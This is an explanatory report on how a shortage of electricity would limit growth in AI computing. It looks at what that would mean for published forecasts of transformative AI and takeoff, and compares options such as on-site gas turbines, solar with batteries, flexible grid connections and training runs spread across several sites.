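# What an electricity bottleneck would mean for AI timelines, takeoff and safety strategy

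## How electricity limits computing, and three kinds of shortage

An electricity bottleneck in artificial intelligence occurs when a lack of usable power, rather than of chips or money, limits how much computing a company or country can add. Computing matters because developers have improved AI systems largely by using more of it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that the computing used to train the most notable AI models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010. If power became scarce, AI might reach a given level of ability later, or developers might find ways to get there with less computing. Researchers disagree about which is more likely.

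A company facing an electricity bottleneck has chips and the money to buy more, but lacks the electricity to run them. Perhaps its data center is finished but the grid connection is two years away, or the gas turbines for the site have not arrived. Meanwhile, the chips lose value because better ones come to market.

The definition excludes a company that is short of both power and chips, because more power alone would not help it. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, describes a simultaneous scramble for electricity, grid connections, manufacturing capacity, chips and capital. It expects a shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need to last through at least the end of 2027. Which of these inputs limits computing can differ between companies and from year to year, and how tight the US power supply is remains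 disputed.

### Power, energy and the size of AI's demand

Power is the rate at which energy is used. One watt is one joule per second, and a gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts. A site that draws 1 GW continuously uses about 8.8 terawatt-hours in a year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers hub* equates 1 GW with the demand of around a million US homes. Epoch AI is a research organization that estimates the size of AI data centers from satellite images, permits and company statements. The largest site in its database in late 2026 is SpaceXAI's (formerly xAI's) Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which has 1,246 megawatts (MW) of capacity for its computing equipment.

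The bottleneck concerns power more than energy. A chip needs power the whole time it runs, and a utility that connects a data center has to plan for the hottest afternoon of the year as well as the average day. A region can generate plenty of electricity over a year and still be unable to supply another gigawatt on that afternoon.

Yafah Edelman, Josh You and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated AI's total power capacity at about 30 GW at the end of 2025, roughly the peak demand of New York State. They multiplied the number of AI chips sold by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei by each chip's rated power (roughly the most it can draw for a sustained period), then by 2.5 to cover servers, networks and cooling. Actual consumption was lower because the sales figures, from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, include chips that buyers had received but not yet installed, and because the large sites in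 Epoch's database typically consume 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average.

Later figures are less precise. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) gives "tens of gigawatts" for the middle of 2026 and describes data center power needs as roughly doubling every year, which would bring the total to around 60 GW by the end of 2026. Epoch AI's database allows a second estimate. According to *AI data centers*, it covered 86 sites in September, with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing, and it has since grown to 99 sites with 20.4 GW of capacity. If those sites hold about half of all AI power, the worldwide total is lower, at about 40 GW. A fair guess for December 2026 is therefore 40 to 60 GW.

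These totals cover only AI. Data centers of all kinds used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to the IEA, which is an average draw of about 55 GW. Consumption at AI-focused sites grew by 50 percent that year.

### Where a site's power goes

Less than half of the electricity that enters an AI data center reaches the AI chips. Luke Emberson and Ben Cottier of Epoch AI worked out the shares from the specifications of a recent Nvidia system and industry surveys of cooling. Of every 100 MW entering the data center, cooling, lighting and electrical losses take about 29 MW at peak. Network switches and management computers take 9 MW, and the ordinary processors, links and storage inside the servers take 22 MW. That leaves about 41 MW for the AI chips.

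Published figures for the same site can differ because some give IT power and others give facility power. IT power covers the chips, servers and network equipment. Facility power also includes cooling and losses, and is 1.3 times as much across the sites in Epoch's database. Announcements of "gigawatt campuses" often refer to facility power, and often to the planned size. Outside estimates are also uncertain. In Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the estimate of a site's IT power has an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

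Better cooling can get more computing from a fixed electricity supply, but the gain is limited. Emberson and Cottier's figures imply that eliminating all cooling power and electrical losses would give an operator 1.4 times as much power for computing, an increase that could happen only once.

### From watts to calculations

The link between electricity and computing is an identity:

compute (operations per second) = power to the chips (joules per second) × hardware efficiency (operations per joule)

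Compute here means the amount of calculation available or used. Analysts count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps, or in H100-equivalents. The H100 is the Nvidia chip that AI companies used most in 2023 and 2024. It performs at most about 2,000 trillion operations per second at the low numerical precision now common in AI. A data center with a million H100-equivalents can do as many operations per second as a million H100s, whatever chips it holds.

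Colossus 2 illustrates the identity. Its 1,246 MW of IT power supports about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or about 2.9 × 10²¹ operations per second at peak. If its chips receive the same share of IT power as in Emberson and Cottier's breakdown, they draw about 715 MW. Dividing peak operations per second by chip power gives roughly 4 trillion operations per joule.

Two sites with the same power can therefore differ widely in compute. Amazon's data center in New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves the AI company Anthropic, has 1,037 MW of IT power and about 818,000 H100-equivalents. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has 824 MW and about 1,019,000 H100-equivalents. Abilene gets about 1.6 times as much peak compute per watt because the sites use different chips.

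### How the growth of compute splits

The same identity holds for growth rates: the yearly growth of compute is the growth of power multiplied by the growth of hardware efficiency.

Axel Campos and Ben Cottier of Epoch AI found that the record for the largest AI data center by IT power has doubled every ten months since the middle of 2024, growing by a factor of 2.3 a year. In a companion analysis, Cottier found that the record for compute at a single site doubled every seven months, or grew by a factor of 3.3 a year. Dividing 3.3 by 2.3 leaves a factor of about 1.4 a year for hardware efficiency. Measured in doublings, power accounted for about 1.2 of compute's 1.7 doublings a year and efficiency for 0.5, so about 70 percent of the growth has come from drawing more electricity.

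The individual numbers are uncertain. The power trend is based on six record-setting events, in two of which New Carlisle broke its own record, and its 90 percent confidence interval runs from 1.9 to 2.7 times a year. When Cottier varied the compute data within their likely errors, the growth rate ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year. Dividing compute growth by power growth could therefore give an efficiency trend anywhere from about 0.9 to 2.7 times a year, so the figure of 1.4 needs other evidence to support it.

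Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40 percent a year. Pilz and colleagues fitted trends to 57 leading AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025 and found that performance grew 2.5 times a year, power 2.0 times and performance per watt 1.34 times. (They fitted each trend separately, so the power and efficiency figures do not multiply exactly to the performance figure.) The split between power and efficiency is much the same as in Epoch's estimates, although Pilz and colleagues cover a longer and mostly earlier period.

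OpenAI's own fleet looks similar. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that the company's power rose from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, while its estimated compute rose from 103,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents over the same two years. Power grew about 9.5-fold and compute about 17-fold, which implies an efficiency gain of about 1.33 times a year. But OpenAI disclosed only the power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that Epoch derived the compute from the power by assuming that OpenAI installed the same mix of chips that Nvidia was selling each year. The power figures therefore show how fast OpenAI grew, but the efficiency gain is weaker evidence because it follows from what is known about Nvidia's chips.

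A chip performs about as many operations per joule in its fourth year as in its first. Pilz and colleagues traced the efficiency gains in their data almost entirely to newer chips, so an operator gets the 1.4-times yearly improvement only by installing them. While the power supply is growing, new chips go into new halls. Once it stops growing, the operator has to remove working chips to make room, and so pays the full price of a new chip but gains only its improvement over the old one.

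### A delay, slower growth and a ceiling

Someone who predicts that "power will be a bottleneck" may have any of three situations in mind, and they have very different consequences.

In a one-off delay, power arrives late and then grows as fast as it did before. A backlog of grid studies that a utility eventually clears would have this effect. With slower growth, power still increases every year but at a lower rate, for instance because turbine factories can't expand fast enough. Under a fixed ceiling, power for AI stops growing, which could happen because of a legal cap or because a region runs out of places to connect to the grid.

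A hypothetical company has 1 GW of power today. On the existing trend, its power would grow by a factor of 2.3 each year and its hardware efficiency by a factor of 1.4. Its efficiency would keep improving at that rate however fast its power grew.

| Case | Power after five years | Compute after five years (today = 1) | Years until compute reaches 350 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend continues | 64 GW | 350 | 5 |
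| Power stands still for one year, then resumes its old growth | 28 GW | 150 | 5.7 |
| Power grows 1.5 times a year | 7.6 GW | 41 | 7.9 |
| Power stays at 1 GW | 1 GW | 5.4 | 17 |

A year without new power sets the company back by less than a year, because chips improve during the wait. It ends up about eight and a half months behind the trend and stays that far behind. If power grows more slowly, the delay keeps increasing. The company is almost three years late in reaching the level of compute that the trend would have delivered in year five, and later still for every level after that. Under a ceiling on power, compute can grow only through hardware efficiency, and the delay grows to more than a decade.

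The first row is also somewhat doubtful, because 64 gigawatts for one company is twice what all the world's AI chips needed at the end of 2025. Growth of 2.3 times a year can't last very long, so the realistic comparison is between milder and harsher slowdowns.

The ceiling is also lower than the table suggests, because the table assumes that the average installed chip improves as fast as the newest one. A company whose power has more than doubled every year owns mostly young chips. When its power stops growing, the average age of its chips starts to rise. If the company replaces a fifth of its chips each year, oldest first, its compute after five years is about 3.7 times today's, rather than 5.4 times. If it replaces none, its compute does not grow. The same aging also lowers the 41 in the row for slower growth.

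A delay and a ceiling look the same during the first year because power doesn't grow in either case. The current evidence is ambiguous in this way. Campos and Cottier found that the planned expansions of New Carlisle and Colossus 2 roughly follow the power trend into early 2027, while the three record-setting sites planned for 2028 have about half the power that the trend predicts. Half the predicted power is one doubling behind, so those sites could be ten months late on an otherwise unchanged trend. They could equally be the start of slower growth, since power grew by a factor of 1.5 a year after the bend when Campos and Cottier allowed the trend line to bend. They regard this as weak evidence at most that the trend will slow. The pattern in Cottier's earlier study of compute looked more like a delay, with no site meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027 and a return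 to trend around the start of 2028.

There are three further reasons for caution. Epoch includes a planned site only after construction has started, and the fastest builders go from empty land to a working data center in under two years, so a large site planned for late 2028 may not have been visible when Campos and Cottier published in September 2026. A smaller site also need not mean a shortage of electricity, since a lack of memory chips, slow construction or local opposition would have the same effect. Finally, the size of the largest site doesn't measure total capacity, because a company that cannot get 3 GW in one place may get 1 GW in each of three.

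### What the computing is for

AI companies use their compute mainly for training, experiments and inference. In training, a model learns patterns from data. According to Ostrovsky, a recent leading language model takes around 10²⁶ operations to train, which Colossus 2 could perform in about ten hours at its theoretical peak, though real workloads fall short of that peak. Experiments test research ideas, most of which never become part of a product. Together, they use many times as much compute as the final training run. Inference means running a finished model to do work, such as answering a question or writing a program.

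Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training in 2025, a smaller share than in 2024, and the rest for inference. A company short of power has to divide its compute more carefully, because using power to serve customers brings in revenue but leaves researchers less for the experiments that lead to the next model.

An AI system's capability also depends on its algorithms. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a given capability, as training methods, data and model designs improve. Effective compute is compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If researchers halved the compute needed for a given capability every year, a company under a fixed power ceiling could still multiply its effective compute by up to 2.8 each year, a factor of 1.4 from new chips times a factor of 2 from better algorithms. One of the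 main disagreements about how a ceiling would affect AI progress is whether algorithms would keep improving at the same pace without a growing supply of compute for experiments.

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, and "AI timelines" are estimates of when it will arrive. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it, which might take months or decades. A power shortage could affect timelines or takeoff, depending on when it begins. A delay that ends before AI matches human researchers would mostly postpone the start of takeoff, while a ceiling that first limits computing after that point could only slow takeoff.

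## What published AI forecasts assume about electricity

Estimating how much a power shortage would delay transformative AI requires a forecast date that assumes no shortage, which published forecasts don't always provide. Some forecasters assume that growth in computing will slow in later years for several reasons, including energy, so adding a delay for scarce power may count the same shortage twice. Others calculated how much electricity AI would need and assumed it would be available.

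### Early models had no variable for power

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020) estimated how many operations it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain. Cotra then asked when a developer could afford them, given growing budgets, cheaper chips and better algorithms. The report counted electricity only as part of the cost of computing. Her median date for transformative AI was 2050.

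Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) kept the brain-based requirement and added a feedback loop in which AI gradually takes over AI research, which speeds up the remaining automation. Davidson's own settings gave 2040. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), computing and algorithms then improved faster than he expected, and the same model with newer data gives a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

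*GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI whose median settings give 2034, comes closer to representing a shortage because it includes adjustment costs, which make extra computing capacity more expensive the faster investors try to expand it. A user could imitate scarce power by raising these costs, but the model would not distinguish a shortage of electricity from a shortage of chips. Investors can also overcome adjustment costs by spending enough, whereas a utility with no spare capacity may be unable to connect another site this year at any price.

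In all three models, a user has to enter a power shortage by hand as slower growth in computing. How far this moves the forecast date depends on how much of the remaining progress was expected to come from computing rather than algorithms.

### Forecasts that count gigawatts

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) examined whether the amount of computing used in training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It considered four possible limits: electricity supply, chip manufacturing, training data, and the delays that build up when a very large model processes data step by step.

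The researchers started from Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model trained on 16,000 H100 chips that needed about 27 MW in total. A run on the 2030 trend would be 5,000 times as large. But they expected chips to be 4 times as efficient by then, a switch to lower-precision arithmetic to double that efficiency, and training runs to last 3 times as long. Together, these changes cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the 2030 run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or roughly 6 GW.

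On the supply side, they expected the capacity of all US data centers to grow from about 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030. Other services would use 60 GW of that, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the company with the most AI capacity had a third of the total and used 80 percent of its share for a single training run across many sites, the run could draw about 8 GW.

The researchers thought power was the limit developers would likely hit first, but they still concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, was feasible, because it would need 6 GW and they estimated that 8 GW would be available. That margin was thin, and their supply estimates ranged from 2 to 45 GW. At 2 GW, the largest run would be about a tenth of the size. Because training runs were growing fourfold a year, a tenfold shortfall would put developers about 20 months behind the trend.

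Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, extrapolated further in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected the largest training cluster to draw about 1 GW in 2026, 10 GW in 2028 and 100 GW in 2030, or more than a fifth of US electricity production. He thought power was probably the biggest constraint on supply, but argued that the US had enough natural gas to meet the demand if it was willing to build. He considered human-level AI plausible by 2027. That date depends on the clusters of 2026 and 2027, so a power shortage starting in 2028 would affect only his predictions for later years.

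*Scaling Intelligence* (2025) gives a more restrained forecast. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organization for the power industry, prepared it with Epoch AI. It projects that the largest training runs will each need 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and more than 4 GW by 2030, up from 100 to 150 MW in 2025. Its model divides the annual growth in training compute (4.2 times) by the expected annual gains in hardware efficiency (33 to 52 percent) and run length (10 to 20 percent). At the middle of each range, power use grows about 2.6 times a year, compared with 2.2 times in the past.

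In this model, power grows faster than before because training runs can't keep getting longer. A run that lasts twice as long needs half the power for the same number of operations, and in recent years developers lengthened their runs by 25 to 50 percent a year. Many runs now take more than 100 days. According to Epoch AI's summary of the work, developers can't lengthen them much further because they want short cycles in a fast-moving field. A developer short of power could still accept a longer run and risk finishing with an outdated method. It could also spread the run over several sites. According to EPRI, engineers have already synchronized data centers 15 to 50 miles apart.

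*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) also treats power as a result of the forecast. Dean wrote it for AI 2027, a scenario in which AI automates AI research during 2027. He expected the total area of AI chips produced to grow 1.65 times a year, limited by advanced packaging (the step that joins processors to memory) and the supply of fast memory. He expected computing performance per unit of chip area to grow 1.35 times a year. He then multiplied his chip totals by the power each chip needs, which gave 15 GW worldwide in 2025, 29 GW in 2026 and 62 GW in 2027. The calculation does not reduce the number of working chips if there is too little electricity to run them.

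| Source | Quantity (GW) | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 study | Largest training run | – | – | – | – | 6 |
| Aschenbrenner | Largest training cluster | – | 1 | – | 10 | 100 |
| EPRI | Largest training run | 0.10–0.15 | – | – | 1–2 | over 4 |
| Epoch AI, November 2026 ranking | Largest site built or planned, IT power | – | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.3 | – |
| Dean | All AI worldwide | 15 | 29 | 62 | – | – |
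| Estimated actual capacity | All AI worldwide | 30 | 40–60 | – | – | – |

### How the gigawatts compare with what companies built

Aschenbrenner's figure for 2026 was about right. In early November, Epoch AI put the largest site, New Carlisle, at about 1.0 GW of IT power. His figure for 2028 looks much too high for a single site. The largest planned site that Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should reach about 2.3 GW that year, so a 10 GW run would need at least four sites of that size working together. The EPRI projection looks more likely to hold because a site large enough for the lower end of its 2028 range already exists, although operators usually divide a site among many jobs.

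AI power capacity has grown faster than most forecasters expected. If about 70 percent of the world's AI capacity is in the United States, the country has roughly 30 to 40 GW today. In 2024, Epoch projected 30 GW for the US in 2030. EPRI projected more than 50 GW for the same year, and in July 2026 Ostrovsky wrote that on current trends it could be 100 GW. Projections that Epoch made or helped to make have therefore more than tripled in two years. This may be partly because earlier estimates of existing capacity were too low. EPRI put US capacity at 5 GW in mid-2025, which is hard to reconcile with 30 GW worldwide a few months later.

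Dean's forecast was too low for a different reason. He expected the world to have about 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI counted roughly 15 million delivered by late that year, so he was close on computing. But he assumed that each would need about 0.75 kilowatts, including its share of the data center, while Epoch's estimates imply nearly 2. In total, the chips needed about twice as much power as he had calculated, and they were delivered anyway. That is some evidence that electricity was not the main limit through 2025, but Epoch's totals include chips waiting for installation, which weakens it.

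Dean's figures also show how a leading company could keep growing for a time if total power did not. He expected the leader's compute to grow 3.4 times a year, with the world's stock growing 2.25 times and the leader's share of it growing 1.5 times. That share would rise from about 5 percent in 2024 to between 15 and 20 percent in 2027. Experiments would use 35 percent of the company's compute at the end of 2027, up from 6 percent in 2026. A company with a fixed supply could therefore multiply its experiments almost sixfold by cutting back on other work, such as serving customers.

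Neither source of growth can last. Epoch AI points out that once the top companies use most of the world's AI compute, their growth depends much more directly on how fast total production grows. A limit on total power would then slow these companies too.

A later forecast built on Dean's work also estimates AI's power demand from chip supply. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's position in AI, cites a 2025 projection by the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, of 435 GW worldwide by 2030. Its own estimate is lower, at about 370 GW by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. The forecast gives the US a little under 70 percent of the total, or about 250 GW. All US power plants produced an average of 477 GW in 2023. Even though data centers don't always run at full capacity, AI would need a large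 part of a much bigger power system, and the forecast does not examine whether utilities could build one.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project replaced the forecasting model behind AI 2027 in December 2025 and has revised its dates several times since. The new model's first major milestone is the Automated Coder, which AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This milestone is well short of transformative AI, but in the model it speeds up the research that leads there.

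In the model, researchers, AI systems and experiment compute together produce better software. As effective compute rises, AI can complete longer programming tasks, until it reaches the Automated Coder milestone. The original version set that threshold from time horizons measured by METR, an organization that tests AI abilities. Since mid-2026 the forecasters have also used how much AI speeds up programmers and how much revenue AI companies earn.

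*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* has no separate variable for energy. It lists energy among the reasons why inputs may grow more slowly, alongside chip production, investment and recruitment, and combines these reasons into one projected path for the leading company's compute. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) approximates the later part of that path with compute growth that falls steadily from 2 times a year in 2030 to 1.25 times a year in 2058. Up to 2029, it uses growth of 2.6 times a year, in line with Epoch's estimates.

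Dividing these rates by the 1.4-fold yearly gain in hardware efficiency gives the implied growth in power use. The leading company's power would grow about 1.9-fold a year until 2029 and 1.4-fold in 2030. Power at the largest single site has recently grown 2.3-fold a year, so the model already includes some slowdown. Even so, the company's power would increase about 17-fold between 2030 and 2040. If it had 10 GW in 2030, it would have around 170 GW in 2040, more than a third of average US electricity production in 2023. The general slowdown in the model would therefore limit growth much less than a fixed ceiling on power.

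The effect of a ceiling depends partly on when the forecaster expects the milestone. In spring 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030. Both work at the AI Futures Project, which moved its dates slightly earlier in its summer revision.

Suppose the leading company's power stopped growing at the start of 2027, so that its compute grew only 1.4 times a year. By mid-2028 it would have about 2.5 times less compute than on METR's path, and by mid-2030 six to eight times less. METR assumes that software efficiency was improving fivefold a year in early 2026. If that continued, effective compute would still grow sevenfold a year, and the shortfall would delay Kokotajlo's date by about six months and Lifland's by about a year. If the company's power instead kept growing 1.5 times a year, the delay would be at most three months.

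These estimates are probably too low, because they assume that researchers would improve software just as quickly with fewer experiments. The AI Futures forecasters expect fewer experiments to slow software progress. When they replaced their earlier model, they projected slower growth in compute and staff, which moved their date for a superhuman coder, a somewhat stronger milestone, back by about a year. Counting experiment compute as an input to research added about another year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a different model and projects that AI would complete month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029 if compute growth slows. Whether the delay is months or years depends mostly on how much software progress relies on compute.

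A power ceiling could matter more for takeoff. In the December 2025 version, with Lifland's settings, AI went from Automated Coder to superintelligence within a year in 26 percent of simulations and within three years in 43 percent. In some of the slower simulations, the acceleration stopped until the company obtained more compute, and a power ceiling would prolong such a stall. It would have less effect on the fastest takeoffs, in which AI's improving judgment about which experiments to run is usually enough to sustain the acceleration.

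Since mid-2026 the forecasters' dates have been conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. This condition excludes government action to slow AI, so any delay from a legal cap on data centers would have to be added to the published dates. A shortage of turbines or transformers is harder to classify. It is a physical limit, so it belongs in the projected inputs, but nobody had updated those since December 2025. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, called the projections somewhat rough and said he had since come to expect more investment in AI. More investment would bring the dates forward only if the companies could power the chips they bought.

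The summer revision also added an explicit simulation of the leading company's training runs, partly so that the forecasters could test policies that reduce developers' compute. A user could represent a power ceiling the same way, by lowering projected compute from the year the ceiling begins.

The last column of the table shows what would change in each forecast if power became the limit.

| Forecast | Treatment of power | Effect of a power limit |
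|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Part of the cost of computing | Later date, through slower growth of compute |
| Davidson, 2023 | No separate variable | Later date, and slower takeoff if compute growth slows during it |
| *GATE* | Folded into the cost of fast expansion | Later date, but the model can't separate power from chips |
| Epoch AI, 2024 study | Supply estimated explicitly | Largest run in 2030 up to ten times smaller, about 20 months behind trend |
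| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Main constraint, which natural gas could relieve | Little change to a 2027 date, large change to the clusters of 2028 and after |
| Dean, 2025 | Calculated from chip production | Fewer working chips, partly offset by the leader's growing share |
| EPRI, 2025 | Demand calculated from the compute trend | Longer training runs, or runs spread over several sites |
| AI Futures Model, 2025–26 | One reason for a general slowdown | Six months to a year for a ceiling from 2027 if software progress holds up, longer if it doesn't |

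## The view that money can overcome most power shortages

All of these estimates of delay depend on power for AI growing much more slowly or not at all. Anson Ho, Yafah Edelman, Josh You and Jean-Stanislas Denain doubt that this will happen. They argue in Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025) that US developers can pay enough to get electricity sooner, and that power bottlenecks will delay construction by months rather than years.

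### Why AI companies can outbid other users

In the largest AI data centers, the chips cost about ten times as much as the power. If the price of power tripled, the combined bill for chips and power would rise by only 18 percent (from 11 units to 13). Few other large electricity users could afford to pay triple for power. Levitt and Giuffre, analysts at S&P Global, expect suppliers who can provide power quickly and independently of the grid to charge a premium.

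Waiting for a grid connection is also expensive. In Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, Jaime Sevilla and Anton Troynikov estimate that the servers for a 10 GW cluster cost about $150 billion, or $15 billion per gigawatt. If servers stay useful for five years, each gigawatt of servers loses about $3 billion in value during a year without power. A large gas plant costs around $2.5 billion per gigawatt, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026). Excluding fuel, a company that already owned the chips could build such a plant, run it for a year until the grid connection arrived, scrap it, and still lose less money than by leaving the chips idle.

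US power supply has barely grown in decades while China's has soared, as pessimists often point out. Ho and colleagues think US supply barely grew because Americans didn't want more electricity. If supply had been unable to keep up with demand, real prices should have risen, but they have been roughly flat for twenty years. Ho and colleagues assume that AI in the US will need 100 GW by 2030, about a tenth of the country's peak capacity. To meet that need, total supply would have to grow 2 to 3 percent a year, which last happened around the 1980s.

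Flat prices show that supply kept up with slow growth, but they are weaker evidence that it can keep up with fast growth. Rob Gramlich of the consulting firm Grid Strategies said that utilities "got out of practice" at building during the years of slow growth (quoted in Arshad 2026, *A 'mismatch in timing'*). *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, starts from the premise that electricity limits US computing more than anything else does. Mark Zuckerberg has said that Meta would probably build bigger clusters if it could get the energy. Ho and colleagues accept that the difficulties are real, but note that the ways around them cost more, so companies have an incentive to push for cheaper power.

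### Gas turbines at the data center

xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis is the best-known case of a company buying its way past a slow grid. When it opened in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid. Rather than wait for a bigger connection, xAI installed 422 MW of gas turbines on the site. Ostrovsky reports that it brought a 140 MW data center online in 122 days. By October 2025 the site was running on grid power outside peak hours and on its own generators during them. The speed came partly from renting turbines and switching some on before the permits arrived, and nitrogen dioxide levels in nearby neighborhoods rose sharply afterwards.

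Developers can get on-site power quickly by using small turbines derived from jet engines. These can take 18 to 24 months from order to operation, compared with 36 to 48 months for the larger and more efficient combined-cycle plants. In a handful of US examples, the small turbines cost over 50 percent more.

Whether many companies can do this at once depends on how many turbines the factories can make. Ho and colleagues add up the production plans of GE Vernova and Siemens and get more than 200 GW by 2030. But the US accounts for about 40 percent of GE Vernova's revenue and 20 percent of Siemens's. If turbine sales followed the same split, 40 to 80 GW would go to American buyers. Grid planners count on about 80 percent of gas capacity at peak demand, which leaves 32 to 64 GW for all American uses, including AI.

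AI companies would have to take the rest from other buyers. Ho and colleagues think they could, and AI already accounted for 65 percent of the most recent orders at Siemens. One company can do this by buying another customer's place in line, but it works less well for all of them together, because once they have outbid everyone else, they are bidding against each other for what the factories can make. Energy Central, a site for the power industry, reported that every major manufacturer had a backlog until at least 2029.

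The IEA has since found more reasons for doubt. Its satellite tracking showed only about a fifth of the on-site gas projects for US data centers had started clearing land or building. Developers also need 30 to 70 percent more generating equipment than their data centers draw, because a site without a grid connection has to cover breakdowns and sudden swings in load. This raises a plant's cost to $3.3–4.3 billion per gigawatt of load, still far less than the servers cost. The larger problem is that each gigawatt of data center then takes up to 1.7 GW of scarce turbines. The IEA expects on-site gas to power 15 to 27 GW of data centers by 2030, mostly in the US, and isn't convinced it will be faster than connecting to the grid at large scale.

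### Solar panels and batteries

Solar power avoids the turbine shortage. By mid-2025, US manufacturers could make 55 GW of panels a year, more than the country was installing. At the 2024 rate of 40 GW a year, installers would add 200 GW in five years. Ho and colleagues divide that by five to estimate that it could support 40 GW of data center load.

A conventional solar farm can wait five to seven years for a grid connection. A developer could avoid the wait by building solar panels, batteries and a little backup gas generation next to the data center, at sites of 100 MW to 1 GW. One proposal that Ho and colleagues cite estimates that such a site would take about two years, but its own ranges for permits and construction add up to two to four years.

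A gigawatt of solar panels covers about 30 square kilometers. By the same factor of five, a 1 GW data center would need 150 square kilometers of panels, two and a half times the area of Manhattan. The Southwest has enough land, but supplying power at night is harder because today's large batteries typically run down after a few hours. Ho and colleagues knew of no plan for a gigawatt-scale data center that would run mainly on solar power.

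### Grid connections with interruptions

Utilities build their grids to meet demand in a few peak hours and have spare capacity the rest of the time. A data center that agreed to draw less power during peak hours could use this spare capacity without waiting for new power plants.

Researchers at Duke University estimated that the grid could take 76 GW of new data centers if they cut their annual consumption by 0.25 percent. That is equivalent to shutting down completely for 22 hours a year, but in practice operators would make partial cuts spread over about 85 hours. A 1 percent cut would make room for 126 GW. An operator could slow its chips during those hours or switch to batteries, which cost about $1,300 per kilowatt for four hours of supply. According to *Works in Progress*, a data center can't be large, come online quickly and have a guaranteed power supply all at once.

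This option is the most promising because it needs the least new equipment. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, favors it in Hyperdimensional's *Out of Thin Air*, partly because he expects shortages of turbines and transformers to last for years. Google has agreed to such arrangements in Indiana and Tennessee.

But nobody has tried flexible connections at anything close to 76 GW, and Ho and colleagues say the Duke estimate may be too optimistic. Spare capacity across a region doesn't help a site whose local lines are full. Technology companies objected when PJM, the largest US grid operator, proposed flexible connections with mandatory cuts if too few data centers volunteered. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie, cited in ITPro's *AI data center growth stymied by power constraints*, concluded that technical, regulatory and economic obstacles were keeping both flexible connections and on-site generation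 from solving the problem.

### One training run at many sites

A power shortage at one location matters less if a company can train a model across several. Sevilla and Troynikov worked out how a 10 GW training run could use 23 sites in the eastern US, each next to a gas plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. A 4,800 km ring of optical fiber would connect them.

Every site would hold a copy of the model. At each step, the sites would divide up a batch of training data, and each would calculate how the model should change based on its share. The sites would then combine these results and update every copy, but combining them might take too long.

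The run would have about 1.8 million steps, so each could take about 4.8 seconds if the run were to finish in 100 days. The designers allowed another quarter of a second per step for communication. A signal would take only 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the ring. Most of the communication time would be spent sending the data, because the imagined model has 72 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). With a link of 6 million gigabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable, each exchange would take about 220 milliseconds. Even if the chips sat idle during every exchange, the run would last at most five days longer.

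The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the $90 billion needed to build the data centers. More points of failure, more complicated software, and permits for fiber across many states are bigger problems and harder to price. Sevilla and Troynikov expect companies to prefer single large campuses and to split training runs across sites only when they have no alternative.

Splitting a run across sites makes power easier to find but doesn't add to the supply. The plants in the design have spare capacity because they run mostly at peak times, when the data centers would have to cut back. Each of the 23 sites would also need its own connection. All are larger than 200 MW, and requests above that size were taking more than 55 months.

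| Option | Time to power | Cost | Possible scale | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small gas turbines on site | 18–24 months from order | Can be over 50% above combined-cycle plants | 15–27 GW by 2030 for all on-site gas | Turbine backlogs, need for spare units |
| Combined-cycle gas plant | 36–48 months from order | About $2,500 per kilowatt | Included above if on site | Turbine backlogs |
| Solar with batteries | 2–4 years off the grid, 5–7 years to connect a solar farm | $1,300 per kilowatt for four-hour batteries, plus panels | About 40 GW of load over five years | Land, nights |
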